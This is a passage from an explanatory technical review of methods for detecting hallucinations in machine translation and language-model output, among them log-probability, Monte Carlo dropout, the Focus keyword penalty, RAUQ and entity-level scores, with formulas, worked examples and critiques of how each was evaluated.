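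All these figures depend on how Guerreiro and colleagues selected the sentences. For each detector, they took the 250 worst-scored translations and sampled 250 more from its worst 0.4%. This excluded any hallucination that no detector scored badly, and a hallucination with a high log-probability could be included only if another detector scored it badly. The dataset therefore can't show how many hallucinations the model wrote with confidence, and it overstates the tested detectors' recall. Most of the correct translations had also scored badly on at least one detector, which makes them harder to tell from hallucinations than a random sample would be and probably lowers the AUROC. Nobody has measured either effect.

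### Monte Carlo dropout

Seq-Logprob uses one pass through the model. Guerreiro and colleagues also tested a measure, based on Monte Carlo dropout, of how much the translation changes when the model is slightly disturbed. Dropout is a training technique that sets a random share of the network's internal values to zero at each step (30% here) so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Developers normally switch it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on.

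The procedure has four steps:

1. Translate the sentence normally, which gives $y$.
2. Translate it ten more times with dropout on, which gives $h_1$ to $h_{10}$. Each pass disables a different random part of the network.
3. Compare each $h_i$ with $y$ using METEOR, a score for how closely the words of two sentences match.
4. Average the ten results:

$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\mathrm{SIM}(h_i,y)$$

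A low average means the original translation was unstable, so the detector flags it. For the Stockholm sentence, one randomised pass produced "Buses and metro tickets are too expensive, especially in Stockholm", which has little in common with the original sentence about a hotel.

The measure caught a good share of the hallucinations and detected them much better than less severe errors, but it found fewer than Seq-Logprob and required ten extra translations. The paper does not explain why it ranked lower. Two correct translations can use quite different words, which would cause false alarms. The model may also repeat a half-memorised sentence across passes, which would make the output look stable. Fully detached hallucinations often contained long stretches of text common in the training data, though only 4 of the 44 distinct ones exactly copied a training sentence.

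In a later test, a dropout-based measure outperformed plain log-probability, reversing the earlier ranking. In *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the individual words that professional editors had changed. They kept the wording fixed, rather than comparing whole translations, and measured how much each token's log-probability varied over ten dropout passes. On output from two dedicated translation models, this variance reached an average precision (a close relative of AUPRC) of 0.47 and 0.26, compared with 0.43 and 0.23 for plain log-probability and 0.34 and 0.17 for random guessing. The gain is small but consistent with the idea that comparing wording was the weak part of the earlier method.

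### Replacing the flagged translations

If a hallucination is unstable, some of the randomised passes may produce a good translation. Guerreiro and colleagues tested this on 200 translations from their dataset that Seq-Logprob had flagged. They generated ten alternatives for each with Monte Carlo dropout, used COMET-QE to choose the best, and asked human annotators to assess the results. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the share of hallucinations fell by about two thirds. Almost all the translations that were already correct stayed correct, which is essential because the system also rewrites correct translations that were flagged by mistake.

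COMET-QE was good at choosing the best of ten candidate translations, although it had failed as a detector. This task requires it to identify a decent translation but not to rank terrible ones. Using Seq-Logprob to choose gave slightly worse results.

The paper concludes that most hallucinations come from bad luck during generation, and that the model could usually have translated the sentence. Fully detached hallucinations were the hardest to repair, which fits the suspicion that they come from memorised text. The standard for a correct translation seems to have been lenient, since one repair counted as successful describes mobile phones that can do everything "except on laundry and dustproofing", where the German refers to laundry and vacuum cleaning.

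Dale and colleagues repeated the experiment with three annotators and 200 sentences, 55% of them originally hallucinated. The rate of hallucination again fell by a factor of 2.5 to 3, but the share of correct translations rose only from 20% to 54% when COMET-QE chose the translation, or to 56% with LaBSE. This does not contradict the 85%, because the sample was harder and the annotators were different, but it suggests that the reduction in hallucinations is the more dependable result. In both experiments, hallucinations that the detector missed went uncorrected.

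### Eighteen language directions

German to English is an easy case because training data are plentiful. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) found that one family of multilingual models hallucinated in more than 10% of translations on average when one of the languages had little training data. Detectors are most needed for such languages, but many rely on models that were also trained on very little data in them.

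*HalOmi* (Dale, Voita et al., 2023) tested detectors on 18 translation directions, including English to and from Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba. The translations came from a 600-million-parameter version of Meta's multilingual model NLLB-200. Professional translators annotated 144 to 197 sentences per direction and graded hallucinations by severity. A detector's score was the share of pairs of translations with different grades that it ranked in the right order, which is the same as AUROC when there are only two grades.

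Seq-Logprob averaged 0.79 on hallucinations, compared with 0.78 for LaBSE and 0.74 for ALTI. The attention-based detector from Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues averaged 0.53, which is close to chance. All three had beaten Seq-Logprob on German-English.

Seq-Logprob stood out for its stability across languages. When *HalOmi* scored hallucinations and omissions together, Seq-Logprob averaged 0.69 for languages with plenty of training data and 0.67 for those with little. LaBSE fell from 0.83 to 0.67, and a detector based on logical entailment fell from 0.79 to 0.52. Seq-Logprob's low combined scores reflect its weakness on omissions, where it scored only 0.56 when tested separately, since a model can assign high probability to every word in a translation that leaves out half the sentence.

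BLASER 2.0-QE, an external model that predicts how similar two sentences are in meaning, matched the best hallucination detectors on well-resourced languages and beat them on the others. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) used it to collect hallucinated translations for training. Its good result in *HalOmi* is also less open to the selection problem, because BLASER was not one of the detectors used to select sentences for the dataset. Part of the dataset was a random sample, and the rest favoured sentences that scored badly on detectors including Seq-Logprob and LaBSE.

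Some English-to-Spanish examples show where mean log-probability fails to identify hallucinations. "Kemet.", a one-word sentence that the model correctly left unchanged, scored −2.76, lower than the −2.58 for "Hasta luego, amigo", whose source was only "Bye". In such short texts, a single rare word determines the score. A translation that added "de Representantes" to "Speaker of the House" scored −0.39. The annotators counted the addition as a hallucination, although many readers would call it a helpful clarification.

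At the level of single words, ALTI beat log-probability, which tended to mark the beginnings of words and sentences as suspicious whether or not they were wrong. For well-resourced languages, it helped to subtract the log-probability that the same token would have had with no source:

$$\log P(w_i \mid x, w_{<i})-\log P(w_i \mid \varnothing, w_{<i})$$

Here $\varnothing$ is an empty source sentence. A value near zero means that the token was about as likely without the source as with it, so the source provided little support for it.

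### Sinhala to English

Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026), in *Fact over Fiction*, compared log-probability with LaBSE and a trained detector for Sinhala, another language with little translation data. They had no labelled natural hallucinations, so they corrupted correct English translations by swapping names, changing numbers, inserting antonyms, exchanging subject and object, or having a model rewrite the sentence at high temperature. They trained the detector to mark the corrupted words. On test sentences, its AUROC was 0.972, compared with 0.882 for LaBSE and 0.880 for log-probability. When they tuned a weighted combination of all three, the best weights were 0.9 for the detector, 0.1 for LaBSE and zero for log-probability.

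This does not prove that log-probability is redundant, because the trained detector had learned from the same kinds of corruption used in the test, and the other two signals had no such training. *HalOmi* had already found that artificial errors can reverse a ranking. ALTI beat Seq-Logprob by 0.83 to 0.72 on hallucinations from a deliberately disturbed model but lost to it on natural ones. The log-probability here was also a sum, not divided by length.

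Yet the 0.880 may itself be an overestimate. A translation model scored sentences it had not written, and it is likely to give a randomly swapped name a low probability. When a model writes a wrong name itself, it has usually given that name a high probability.

Obeysekara and Jayatilleke also ran eight systems on 1,485 real sentences, without human labels. Log-probability correlated only weakly with the trained detector's scores, ranging from −0.103 for a version of NLLB-200 to −0.437. The detector flagged 51 translations by that NLLB-200 model, and 28 of them (55%) were among the model's least confident 30%. The share was also 55% for OPUS-MT, a weaker system with a correlation of −0.369. These counts do not support the researchers' inference that strong systems are largely confident about the errors they still make. The correlation for NLLB-200 is probably low mainly because the detector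 gave nearly all its translations a score of zero. NLLB-200's other 23 flagged translations would have passed a check that caught only its least confident 30%, but some may be harmless paraphrases, which the detector often mistakes for errors.

### Translations by large language models

Large language models now do much machine translation, and their errors are usually smaller than those of earlier systems. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026) tested token probability and entropy on translations by two open models, Aya23 and Llama 3 70B, in which people had marked the mistranslated passages. Both signals had F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 0.12 to 0.13 on both models, compared with 0.04 to 0.06 for random flagging. Sarti and colleagues found the signals similarly weak on Aya23, with an average precision of 0.08 for log-probability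 and 0.10 for entropy, against a chance level of 0.05.

The problem is partly that errors are rare in good translations, and partly that a correct word can get a low probability when it has synonyms, as with "sofa" and "couch" in captions.

Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, describe the opposite problem, in which a translation adds a word or two that fit the context perfectly. In one example, an English sentence about the threat from "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" named no country, but the Dutch translation attributed the programme to North Korea. Their two detectors did not use log-probability, but a language model would probably assign "North Korea" a high probability in that position, perhaps for the same reason that the insertion looks plausible to a reader.

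## Penalising keywords that rest on doubtful earlier words

A false statement early in a long chatbot answer can make related false statements more probable later. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2023) designed a detector for such text, usually called Focus, in *Enhancing Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection with Stronger Focus*. It scores only names and other nouns, and it raises a word's hallucination score if the model attends to doubtful earlier words. On biographies written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, Focus detected errors better than GPT-3's own probabilities did, but much of the improvement came from parts of the method other than the penalty for attending to doubtful words.

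### The second mention of a false year

The motivating example is a short biography of the American gymnast Mackenzie Caquatto. Its first sentence falsely states that she competed at the 2012 Summer Olympics in London, and its last repeats the error by describing her events "at the 2012 Summer Olympics". Zhang and colleagues calculated the probability of each token with LLaMA-30B, an open model from Meta. The first "2012" had a much lower probability than the second. When the model processed "2012 Summer Olympics" in the last sentence, it gave considerable attention to the same phrase in the first.

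Zhang and colleagues call it overconfidence when a false word gets a high probability because the text before it already contains false information. They attribute this partly to exposure bias, a mismatch between training and generation. During training, a language model predicts each token of an existing text from the actual tokens before it, even where it would have predicted something else. During generation, it continues from its own tokens, and it has had little training in continuing from its own mistakes.

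Exposure bias may contribute, but the model would probably assign the second "2012" a high probability anyway, because a biography that mentions one Olympic Games is likely to mention the same Games again.

The paper calls this process hallucination propagation. The term refers to errors spreading from an earlier sentence to a later one within the same text, not between documents or models.

Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, found a similar pattern over much shorter distances. They used RAGTruth, a collection of model answers with the hallucinated passages marked, and recomputed the probabilities for four open chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Token entropy separated the first token of a hallucinated passage from correct tokens with an AUROC close to 0.8. For later tokens in the same passage, the AUROC was only slightly above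 0.5. The median passage was six to eight tokens long, so entropy barely distinguished most hallucinated tokens from correct ones.

Snel and Oh did not compare false phrases with true phrases of the same kind, so some of the first token's signal may come from the ordinary difficulty of predicting how a new phrase will begin. They also did not examine repeated mentions like the two in the Caquatto text. Still, their result supports the general idea that a model's uncertainty is concentrated where an error starts.

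### Scoring the text with a proxy model

Focus needs the full probability distribution at each position and the model's attention weights. OpenAI's service returned only the five most probable tokens for GPT-3 and no attention weights, so Zhang and colleagues used an open model, such as LLaMA-30B, as a proxy. They gave it GPT-3's finished text, preceded by a prompt introducing a Wikipedia passage about the person in question, and calculated the probability it assigned to each token.

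The method relies on a sufficiently capable proxy giving low probability to false statements because they conflict with what it learned in training. The scores therefore partly reflect the proxy's own training. A proxy can give low probability to a false claim that GPT-3 generated with high probability. But it can also give low probability to a true claim because it learned less than GPT-3, or high probability to a false one because both models learned the same misconception.

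Each token's base score adds two quantities:

$$h_i=-\ell_i+\exp(H_i)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the token log-probability and $H_i$ is the token entropy in nats, both from the proxy. The exponential turns entropy into an effective number of choices, as perplexity does for the mean log-probability. The paper writes the second term as 2 to the power of the entropy in bits, which has the same value.

This makes the entropy term dominate at positions where many tokens are plausible. With fifty equally likely tokens, the negative log-probability of the chosen token is only 3.9, while the entropy term is 50. The base score also cannot fall below 1, because the exponential of zero entropy is 1, and this minimum affects the penalty.

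Focus then discards the scores of all words except keywords, which it finds using spaCy, a program for analysing language. Keywords are named entities of 18 types, including people, places, dates and organisations, and any other nouns. Focus concentrates on these because earlier studies had found that entities were the most frequently hallucinated words, and because people checking a text concentrate on them too. As a result, the method cannot directly score an error in a verb. If a biography stated that a boxer lost a fight he had won, "lost" would have no score.

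### Calculating the penalty

The first keyword in a text keeps its base score. Every later keyword gets a penalty, which depends on the scores of the earlier keywords and on how strongly it attends to each of them. Let $K$ be the set of keyword positions and $A_{ij}$ the attention from token $i$ to an earlier token $j$. A Transformer has many attention heads, which each compute their own weights, and Focus takes the largest weight for that pair of tokens from any head in any layer. It then rescales the weights so that they add up to one over the earlier keywords:

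$$\omega_{ij}=\frac{A_{ij}}{\sum_{k<i,\;k\in K}A_{ik}}$$

The new score of keyword $i$ is

$$\hat h_i=h_i+\gamma\sum_{j<i,\;j\in K}\omega_{ij}\,\hat h_j$$

where $\gamma$ is a decay factor between 0 and 1, usually 0.9 in the experiments. The second term is the penalty.

Suppose the proxy gives a later keyword a base score of 1.2, which indicates little doubt. The keyword attends with weight 0.7 to an earlier keyword scoring 6.0 and with weight 0.3 to one scoring 2.0. The weighted sum is 0.7 × 6.0 + 0.3 × 2.0 = 4.8. Multiplying by 0.9 gives a penalty of 4.32, which raises the later keyword's score to 5.52, so it is now rated nearly as doubtful as the word it repeats or depends on.

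The sum uses the earlier keywords' new scores, which include their own penalties, so a penalty can carry through several keywords. If a third keyword with a base score of 1.1 attends only to the one scoring 5.52, its penalty is 4.97 and its new score is 6.07. The decay factor shrinks the contribution at each step, but each keyword also adds its own base score, so the total can keep rising.

The total can rise even when the proxy's predictions show no uncertainty. If every keyword in a chain has the minimum base score of 1 and attends only to the one before it, the first four new scores are 1, 1.9, 2.71 and 3.44, and later scores approach 10. Keywords late in a text therefore tend to score higher than early ones, whether or not they are false. The paper does not discuss this effect, which could help detection if errors are more common towards the end of a text and harm it otherwise.

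The formulas above follow the paper's prose, which restricts the sum to previous keywords. The paper's printed formula for the weights instead tests whether the current token is a keyword, which, taken literally, would let every earlier token contribute, including words such as "the" and "at". *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) describes a third version, in which all earlier tokens share the attention weights but only keywords have scores above zero. If half the keyword's attention in the worked example went to non-keywords, this version would halve the keyword's penalty to 2.16. When comparing two implementations of Focus, it helps to check which version each one uses.

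The score of a sentence or a whole passage is the average score of all its keywords.

### Correcting low probabilities for true words

Zhang and colleagues also tried to reduce false alarms from what they call underconfidence, meaning low probabilities for true words. Their example is the true statement that Caquatto was born in 1992. After "Caquatto was born in", the proxy could assign probability to places such as West Chester or Coral Springs as well as to years. This lowers the probability of "1992" for a reason unrelated to whether the year is right.

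A person checking the year would compare it only with other years. In probability terms, if $C$ is the set of suitable candidates, the corrected value is

$$P(w_i\mid w_{<i},C)=\frac{P(w_i\mid w_{<i})}{\sum_{v\in C}P(v\mid w_{<i})}$$

Suppose "1992" has a probability of 0.05 and all plausible years together have 0.10. Its corrected probability is then 0.5.

Building the candidate set directly is difficult because a model's tokens are often fragments of words. Focus instead inserts a label such as "<DATE>" before each named entity, which prompts the proxy to continue with words of that type. In the Caquatto example, the three most probable tokens after the label all relate to dates, and the probability of "West", previously the most likely token, falls to 0.03. Focus then treats every token with a probability above 0.01 as a candidate. It does not score the labels or use them in the penalty.

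A second correction compensates for the low probabilities that models tend to give rare words. It multiplies each token's probability by its inverse document frequency, which is higher for tokens found in fewer documents, and rescales the results so they add up to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and inverse document frequencies of 1 and 3, the corrected probabilities are 0.33 and 0.67. The researchers took the frequencies from a sample of a million documents.

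Focus makes both corrections first, then calculates the base scores and works through the text from left to right, adding penalties. The corrections apply to false names and dates as well as true ones, so they can hide errors as well as reduce false alarms.

### Biographies by GPT-3

The main test used the WikiBio GPT-3 dataset from *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023). It contains 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3, with a human label for each of their 1,908 sentences. A sentence is "major inaccurate" if it is irrelevant to the subject, "minor inaccurate" if it contains a false statement that a web search can expose, and accurate otherwise. About 73% of the sentences have one of the two inaccurate labels.

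One kind of baseline used GPT-3's own probabilities, either the average over a sentence or the lowest of any token in it. The other was SelfCheckGPT, which samples 20 more passages from GPT-3 on the same subject and checks whether they agree with the original. If GPT-3 has not learned where someone was born, the samples are likely to name different places. Focus needs no extra samples but requires a large open model.

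The table gives the main results, multiplied by 100 as in the paper. The first three columns give AUPRC for finding inaccurate, major inaccurate and accurate sentences. The major inaccurate column leaves out passages in which every sentence was major inaccurate. The last two columns correlate scores for whole passages with human judgements. Spearman correlation uses only the order of the passages, while Pearson also depends on the size of the scores.

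| Method | Inaccurate | Major inaccurate | Accurate | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 72.96 | 29.72 | 27.04 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3, mean log-probability | 83.21 | 38.89 | 53.97 | 57.04 | 53.93 |
| GPT-3, least probable token | 87.51 | 35.88 | 50.46 | 57.83 | 55.69 |
| SelfCheckGPT, combined | 87.33 | 44.37 | 61.83 | 69.05 | 67.77 |
| Focus, LLaMA-7B | 84.26 | 40.20 | 57.04 | 64.47 | 54.73 |
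| Focus, LLaMA-30B | 89.79 | 48.80 | 65.69 | 77.15 | 73.24 |
| Focus, LLaMA-65B | 89.94 | 48.69 | 64.90 | 76.80 | 73.01 |

With LLaMA-30B as the proxy, Focus beat all these baselines on every measure. Its lead was small for finding inaccurate sentences, where scoring by GPT-3's least probable token came 2.3 points behind, and larger elsewhere. The comparison with GPT-3's probabilities is somewhat uneven, because those scores were calculated without keyword selection, the penalty or the corrections. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 would do much better with the same treatment, but they could not test this because they lacked its attention weights.

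Another version of *SelfCheckGPT*, which uses ChatGPT to judge whether each sentence is consistent with the sampled passages, scored 93.42, 53.19, 67.09, 78.32 and 78.30. It beat Focus on all five measures, whichever proxy Focus used. Zhang and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it appeared during their own work and requires many ChatGPT queries. Focus therefore required less extra text to be generated, but it was soon no longer the most accurate method.

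The choice of proxy made a large difference. Across the 22 models tested, larger members of a family usually did better, as did families that performed well on other language tasks. The smallest, OPT-125M, had an AUPRC of 73.88 for inaccurate sentences, barely above chance, and its passage scores correlated slightly negatively with human judgements. LLaMA-7B beat GPT-3's mean log-probability on every measure, although GPT-3 had about 25 times as many parameters. Larger models were not always better even within a family, since LLaMA-65B was slightly worse than LLaMA-30B on four of the five measures.

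### How much does the penalty contribute?

Zhang and colleagues started with the average base score over all tokens and added the parts of the method one at a time. These are the results for LLaMA-30B.

| Version | Inaccurate | Major inaccurate | Accurate | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 82.07 | 41.47 | 47.22 | 51.03 | 37.29 |
| Keywords only | 83.01 | 41.57 | 45.82 | 56.07 | 44.77 |
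| Penalty added | 86.68 | 45.27 | 54.93 | 59.08 | 55.84 |
| Entity types added | 88.89 | 46.92 | 65.12 | 76.82 | 71.49 |
| Word rarity added | 89.79 | 48.80 | 65.69 | 77.15 | 73.24 |

The penalty gave the largest gain of any step in finding both groups of inaccurate sentences, at 3.7 points for each group. Entity types gave the largest gain on the other three measures, including 17.7 points of Pearson correlation, compared with 3.0 for the penalty. The order of the steps may affect these figures. For example, the penalty might add less once entity types have corrected the probabilities it relies on.

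The researchers also varied the decay factor for LLaMA-30B. A factor of zero removes the penalty, and most measures improved as the factor increased. Performance declined above 0.8, apparently because too much emphasis on earlier words does some harm. The main experiments nevertheless used 0.9.

Results for the other proxies are broadly consistent. Adding the penalty to keyword scores improved the AUPRC for inaccurate sentences with all but Vicuna-7B of the 22 models, and improved Spearman correlation with all 22. Pearson correlation fell with LLaMA-13B, LLaMA-65B, LLaMA-2-70B and RedPajama-7B. With LLaMA-65B, it fell from 58.01 to 54.92, while Spearman correlation rose from 49.44 to 56.69.

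The size of the penalties may explain this difference. A few positions where many words are plausible can produce very large base scores, which the penalty passes on to later keywords. Some passages then have extreme scores, which can lower Pearson correlation even if the passages are ranked better.

Two examples in the paper show how much the penalty can raise a sentence's score. In one, GPT-3 described the musician Paul Taylor as an American singer-songwriter and then, wrongly, as lead singer of the band Winger, in which he played keyboards and guitar. The penalty raised the score of the second sentence from 12.38 to 133.96. In the other, GPT-3 stated that C. V. Ananda Bose was a member of India's delegation to the United Nations in 1951, then repeated the sentence with the year 1952. The penalty raised the score of the repeated sentence from 1.36 to 53.53. The paper describes this as a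 rise of about fifty-fold, but it is closer to 39-fold.

The Bose sentence demonstrates the penalty better, because the base score alone would not have exposed the error. The proxy's uncertainty about it was very low, since the sentence before it was nearly identical. The Paul Taylor sentence scored well above 5.63, the average for accurate sentences, even before the penalty. A fair test would compare each final score with those of true sentences in the same position, because the penalty raises their scores too. The paper does not give that comparison for either example.

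The entity labels also have mixed effects. Without them, the average base score was 14.99 for major inaccurate sentences, 9.70 for minor inaccurate ones and 5.63 for accurate ones. With them, the averages were 4.09, 3.79 and 2.75. The labels removed much irrelevant uncertainty, but they also left little difference between the scores of major and minor inaccurate sentences. For 16 of the 22 proxies, adding the labels made major inaccurate sentences harder to find. The labels also lowered Pearson correlation for four older models, GPT-J-6B, GPT-NeoX-20B, OPT-1.3B and OPT-13B, which may have been less able to follow the instruction about types.

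Focus also depends on spaCy assigning the right types. Zhang and colleagues note that spaCy could label a television drama called "The Great Ambition" as an organisation, which would raise the proxy's probabilities for the wrong kind of name. The list of types in spaCy also lacks some specialised categories, such as vehicles and food. A proxy trained before an event may give a low probability to a correct report of it.

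### Summaries by smaller models

The penalty helped much less with summaries. Zhang and colleagues tested Focus on two collections of summaries by small models. The proxy was a version of LLaMA-30B trained to follow instructions. In XSumFaith, 90.4% of the 984 summaries were hallucinated, compared with 57.4% of the 1,242 in FRANK. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on hallucinated summaries and on sound ones, is easier to interpret here than AUPRC because chance is 50% for both collections.

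| Version | XSumFaith | FRANK |
|---|---|---|
| Before the penalty | 56.24% | 78.79% |
| Penalty added | 57.77% | 79.46% |
| Entity types added | 64.77% | 80.31% |
| Word rarity added | 64.81% | 80.70% |

The penalty improved balanced accuracy by 1.5 points on XSumFaith and 0.7 on FRANK. It lowered the AUPRC for hallucinated summaries on XSumFaith from 92.65 to 92.34, where chance was 90.40. The paper acknowledges that the penalty alone made little difference. One likely reason on XSumFaith is that its summaries are single sentences, so each keyword has few earlier keywords that could pass on a penalty.

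The researchers also changed the method for FRANK. The errors in FRANK include wrong verbs, pronouns and prepositions, which keyword selection ignores, so they scored every token. They dropped the entropy term, because negative log-probability worked better alone, and reduced the decay factor to 0.4. The version of FRANK they used excluded summaries labelled as containing information absent from the source, because that information might be true. The FRANK result is therefore evidence for a modified version of Focus on a selected set of errors, and does not show that the settings chosen for biographies transfer to other kinds of text.

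### Passing doubt from one token to the next

In *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) present RAUQ, a later method that also carries doubt forward. They credit Focus for the idea but argue that it uses attention only to supplement probability and entropy. RAUQ looks only at attention to the immediately preceding token, and it needs no proxy if the model that wrote the answer is open.

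The RAUQ paper reports that a few attention heads usually attend strongly to the preceding token, but much less when the model writes something false. For example, Llama 3.1 8B answered that Henry VIII holds a falcon in his portrait, when the correct answer was gloves and a dagger. One head's attention to the preceding token dropped sharply at "falcon". Averaging all the heads in a layer largely hid this pattern, so RAUQ selects the head with the highest average attention to preceding tokens.

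For each layer, it then calculates a confidence $c_i$ for every token:

$$c_1=P(w_1\mid x),\qquad c_i=\alpha P(w_i\mid x,w_{<i})+(1-\alpha)\,A_{i,i-1}\,c_{i-1}$$

Here $A_{i,i-1}$ is the selected head's attention to the preceding token, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the current token's own probability. Low confidence at one token lowers the confidence of the next. The answer's uncertainty is the average negative logarithm of these confidence values, taken from the middle layer that gives the highest result.

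Carrying confidence forward improved RAUQ's average score, but not its score on every dataset. The score is the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much the quality of the remaining answers improves when a system discards the most uncertain ones (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Across twelve datasets with Llama 3.1 8B, the average rose from 0.388 when RAUQ used attention without carrying confidence forward to 0.413 when it did both. The ratio rose from 0.332 to 0.394 on French-to-English translation but fell from 0.412 to 0.370 on XSum's single-sentence summaries.

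In the same paper's main comparison, across four models and three kinds of task, Focus averaged 0.317, below ordinary perplexity at 0.357 and RAUQ at 0.384. A simplified Focus without the proxy, entity types or word rarity reached 0.326. The full method's success on GPT-3's biographies therefore did not carry over to this wider range of tasks.

RAUQ is better suited to errors a few tokens long, like those Snel and Oh studied, than to the Caquatto example. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, the value for models without instruction training, each step from one token to the next multiplies the earlier confidence by at most 0.8. The second "2012" comes 29 words after the first, so the first one's confidence has a weight of at most about 0.0015 in the second's score. Focus can connect the two mentions directly through attention at any distance.

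### True words and confident first errors

The penalty changes the suspicion score but not the text, so the biography still states twice that Caquatto competed in 2012. A person or another system has to decide what to do about it. Other methods check doubtful words while the model is still writing, before it can build on an error.

A true word also gets a penalty if it attends to a false one. In the Caquatto passage, the correct birth year of 1992 comes after the false claim about the Olympics, and any attention to that claim would raise the year's score. If a true but obscure birthplace has a low probability at first mention, every later mention can be penalised too. When Yeh and colleagues tested Focus on individual entities, the penalty caught more errors late in sentences but also appeared to raise the scores of some correct entities.

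A high attention weight between two words does not show whether the later sentence repeats the earlier claim, depends on it, or corrects it. If a later sentence corrected the claim that Caquatto competed in 2012, its keywords would probably attend strongly to the original error and get a large penalty.

The opposite problem arises when the proxy gives the first error a high probability. Suppose a biography begins with a false birthplace to which the proxy gives a probability of 0.99, with the remaining 0.01 on one other token. The birthplace's base score is 1.07, and a later keyword that attends only to it gets a penalty of 0.96. A true birthplace with the same probabilities would produce the same penalty. The false birthplace can then influence the rest of the biography without making any of it look more doubtful than a true one would.

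Popular misconceptions are a likely source of such errors. Vazhentsev and colleagues examined Llama 3.1 8B's answers to questions from the TruthfulQA test and found that most of the wrong answers with low RAUQ scores were common misconceptions.

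## Testing the scores on individual names, dates and other entities

Zhang and colleagues judged Focus by how well it ranked sentences and passages, but someone reading a biography needs to know which name or date to check. In *HalluEntity* (the published version of *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*), Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) tested Focus and four other scores on single words and phrases in 157 biographies by ChatGPT. Focus did best by a wide margin, yet most of the entities it flagged were correct.

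### From checked facts to labelled words

The biographies come from FActScore, an earlier collection in which each text has a list of atomic facts, short sentences that each state one thing. Each fact has a label for whether the subject's Wikipedia page supports it. The sentence "Lanny Flaherty is an American actor born on December 18, 1949, in Pensacola, Florida" breaks into separate facts about his nationality, profession, birth date and birthplace.

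Yeh and colleagues converted the fact labels into word labels by comparing facts with the same sentence structure. Each word that differs between two such facts takes the label of the fact it appears in. In the Flaherty sentence, "American" counts as correct and "December 18, 1949" as hallucinated. If no other fact has the same structure, the fact's most informative words take its label. All other words, such as "he", "in" and "was born", count as correct.

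GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, did this mapping from two worked examples, and the researchers then checked and corrected the whole dataset. Where they kept GPT-4o's division into entities, its labels agreed closely with theirs (a kappa of 0.94). The original FActScore labels are less reliable because they rely on Wikipedia pages, which leave out many true facts about a person. The researchers searched the web when GPT-4o and FActScore disagreed, but a true claim that both marked as false would have stayed mislabeled.

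The resulting dataset has 18,785 entities, 15% of them hallucinated. An "entity" here is any meaningful unit of text, so even "is", "an" and a comma each count as one. A detector can avoid many false alarms on this dataset just by ignoring such words and punctuation.

### Claim-conditioned probability and SAR

Three of the five scores are the negative token log-probability (which the paper calls likelihood), token entropy and Focus. The other two are each meant to correct a known fault in log-probability.

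Claim-conditioned probability (CCP), from the fact-checking study by Fadeeva and colleagues, deals with synonyms. It takes the ten most probable tokens at a position and puts each in place of the token in the text. A second model, trained to judge whether one statement implies or contradicts another, then sorts the alternatives. If $E_i$ is the set that preserves the meaning and $C_i$ the set that contradicts it, the score is

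$$\mathrm{CCP}_i=-\log\frac{\sum_{v\in E_i}P(v\mid w_{<i})}{\sum_{v\in E_i\cup C_i}P(v\mid w_{<i})}$$

Suppose a text reads "The play opened in autumn", and the probabilities after "in" were 0.4 for "autumn", 0.3 for "fall", 0.2 for "London" and 0.1 for "spring". The negative log-probability of "autumn" is 0.92, which suggests the model was unsure. CCP adds the probability of "fall" to that of "autumn" because the words mean the same thing, and ignores "London" because it is a place rather than a time. Only "spring" contradicts "autumn", so the score is −log(0.7/0.8), or 0.13.

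Shifting Attention to Relevance (SAR) deals with words that carry little meaning. It multiplies each token's negative log-probability by a weight:

$$\mathrm{SAR}_i=-\ell_i\,\bigl(1-\cos(\mathbf{e}(w),\mathbf{e}(w_{\setminus i}))\bigr)$$

Here $\mathbf{e}(w)$ is a vector that represents the meaning of the sentence, $\mathbf{e}(w_{\setminus i})$ is the vector after deleting token $i$, and the cosine measures their similarity. Two tokens that each have a probability of 0.2 have the same negative log-probability, 1.61. If deleting "the" leaves a similarity of 0.99, its score is 0.016. If deleting "gymnast" leaves a similarity of 0.90, its score is ten times as high.

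For all five, the score of an entity is the average over its tokens.

### How many of the flags are right?

Yeh and colleagues used 17 open models as proxies. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, with a last row added for a detector that flags every entity. Precision and recall are measured at the threshold where each score's F1 was highest.

| Score | AUROC | AUPRC | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
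| Likelihood | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| CCP | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Focus | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| Flag everything | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 1.00 |

Likelihood and entropy are barely better than flagging everything. CCP is no better by F1, and the same happened with 16 of the 17 proxies. This is probably because CCP is exactly zero whenever none of the ten alternatives contradicts the text. If many false entities score zero, no threshold can catch them without flagging the whole biography. CCP's highest scores were more informative, so its AUPRC is well above that of likelihood.

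An average biography has 120 entities, of which about 18 are false. Focus would flag about 31 entities, 12 false and 19 correct, and would miss the other six errors. This is useful to a reader willing to look up every flagged item, who would find two thirds of the errors by checking a quarter of the entities. Deleting the flagged items without checking them would remove more true details than false ones. Likelihood would flag about 74 entities to catch 13 errors.

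Even these figures somewhat overstate performance in practice, because the researchers chose each threshold using the labels of the same biographies. A user would have to set the threshold in advance.

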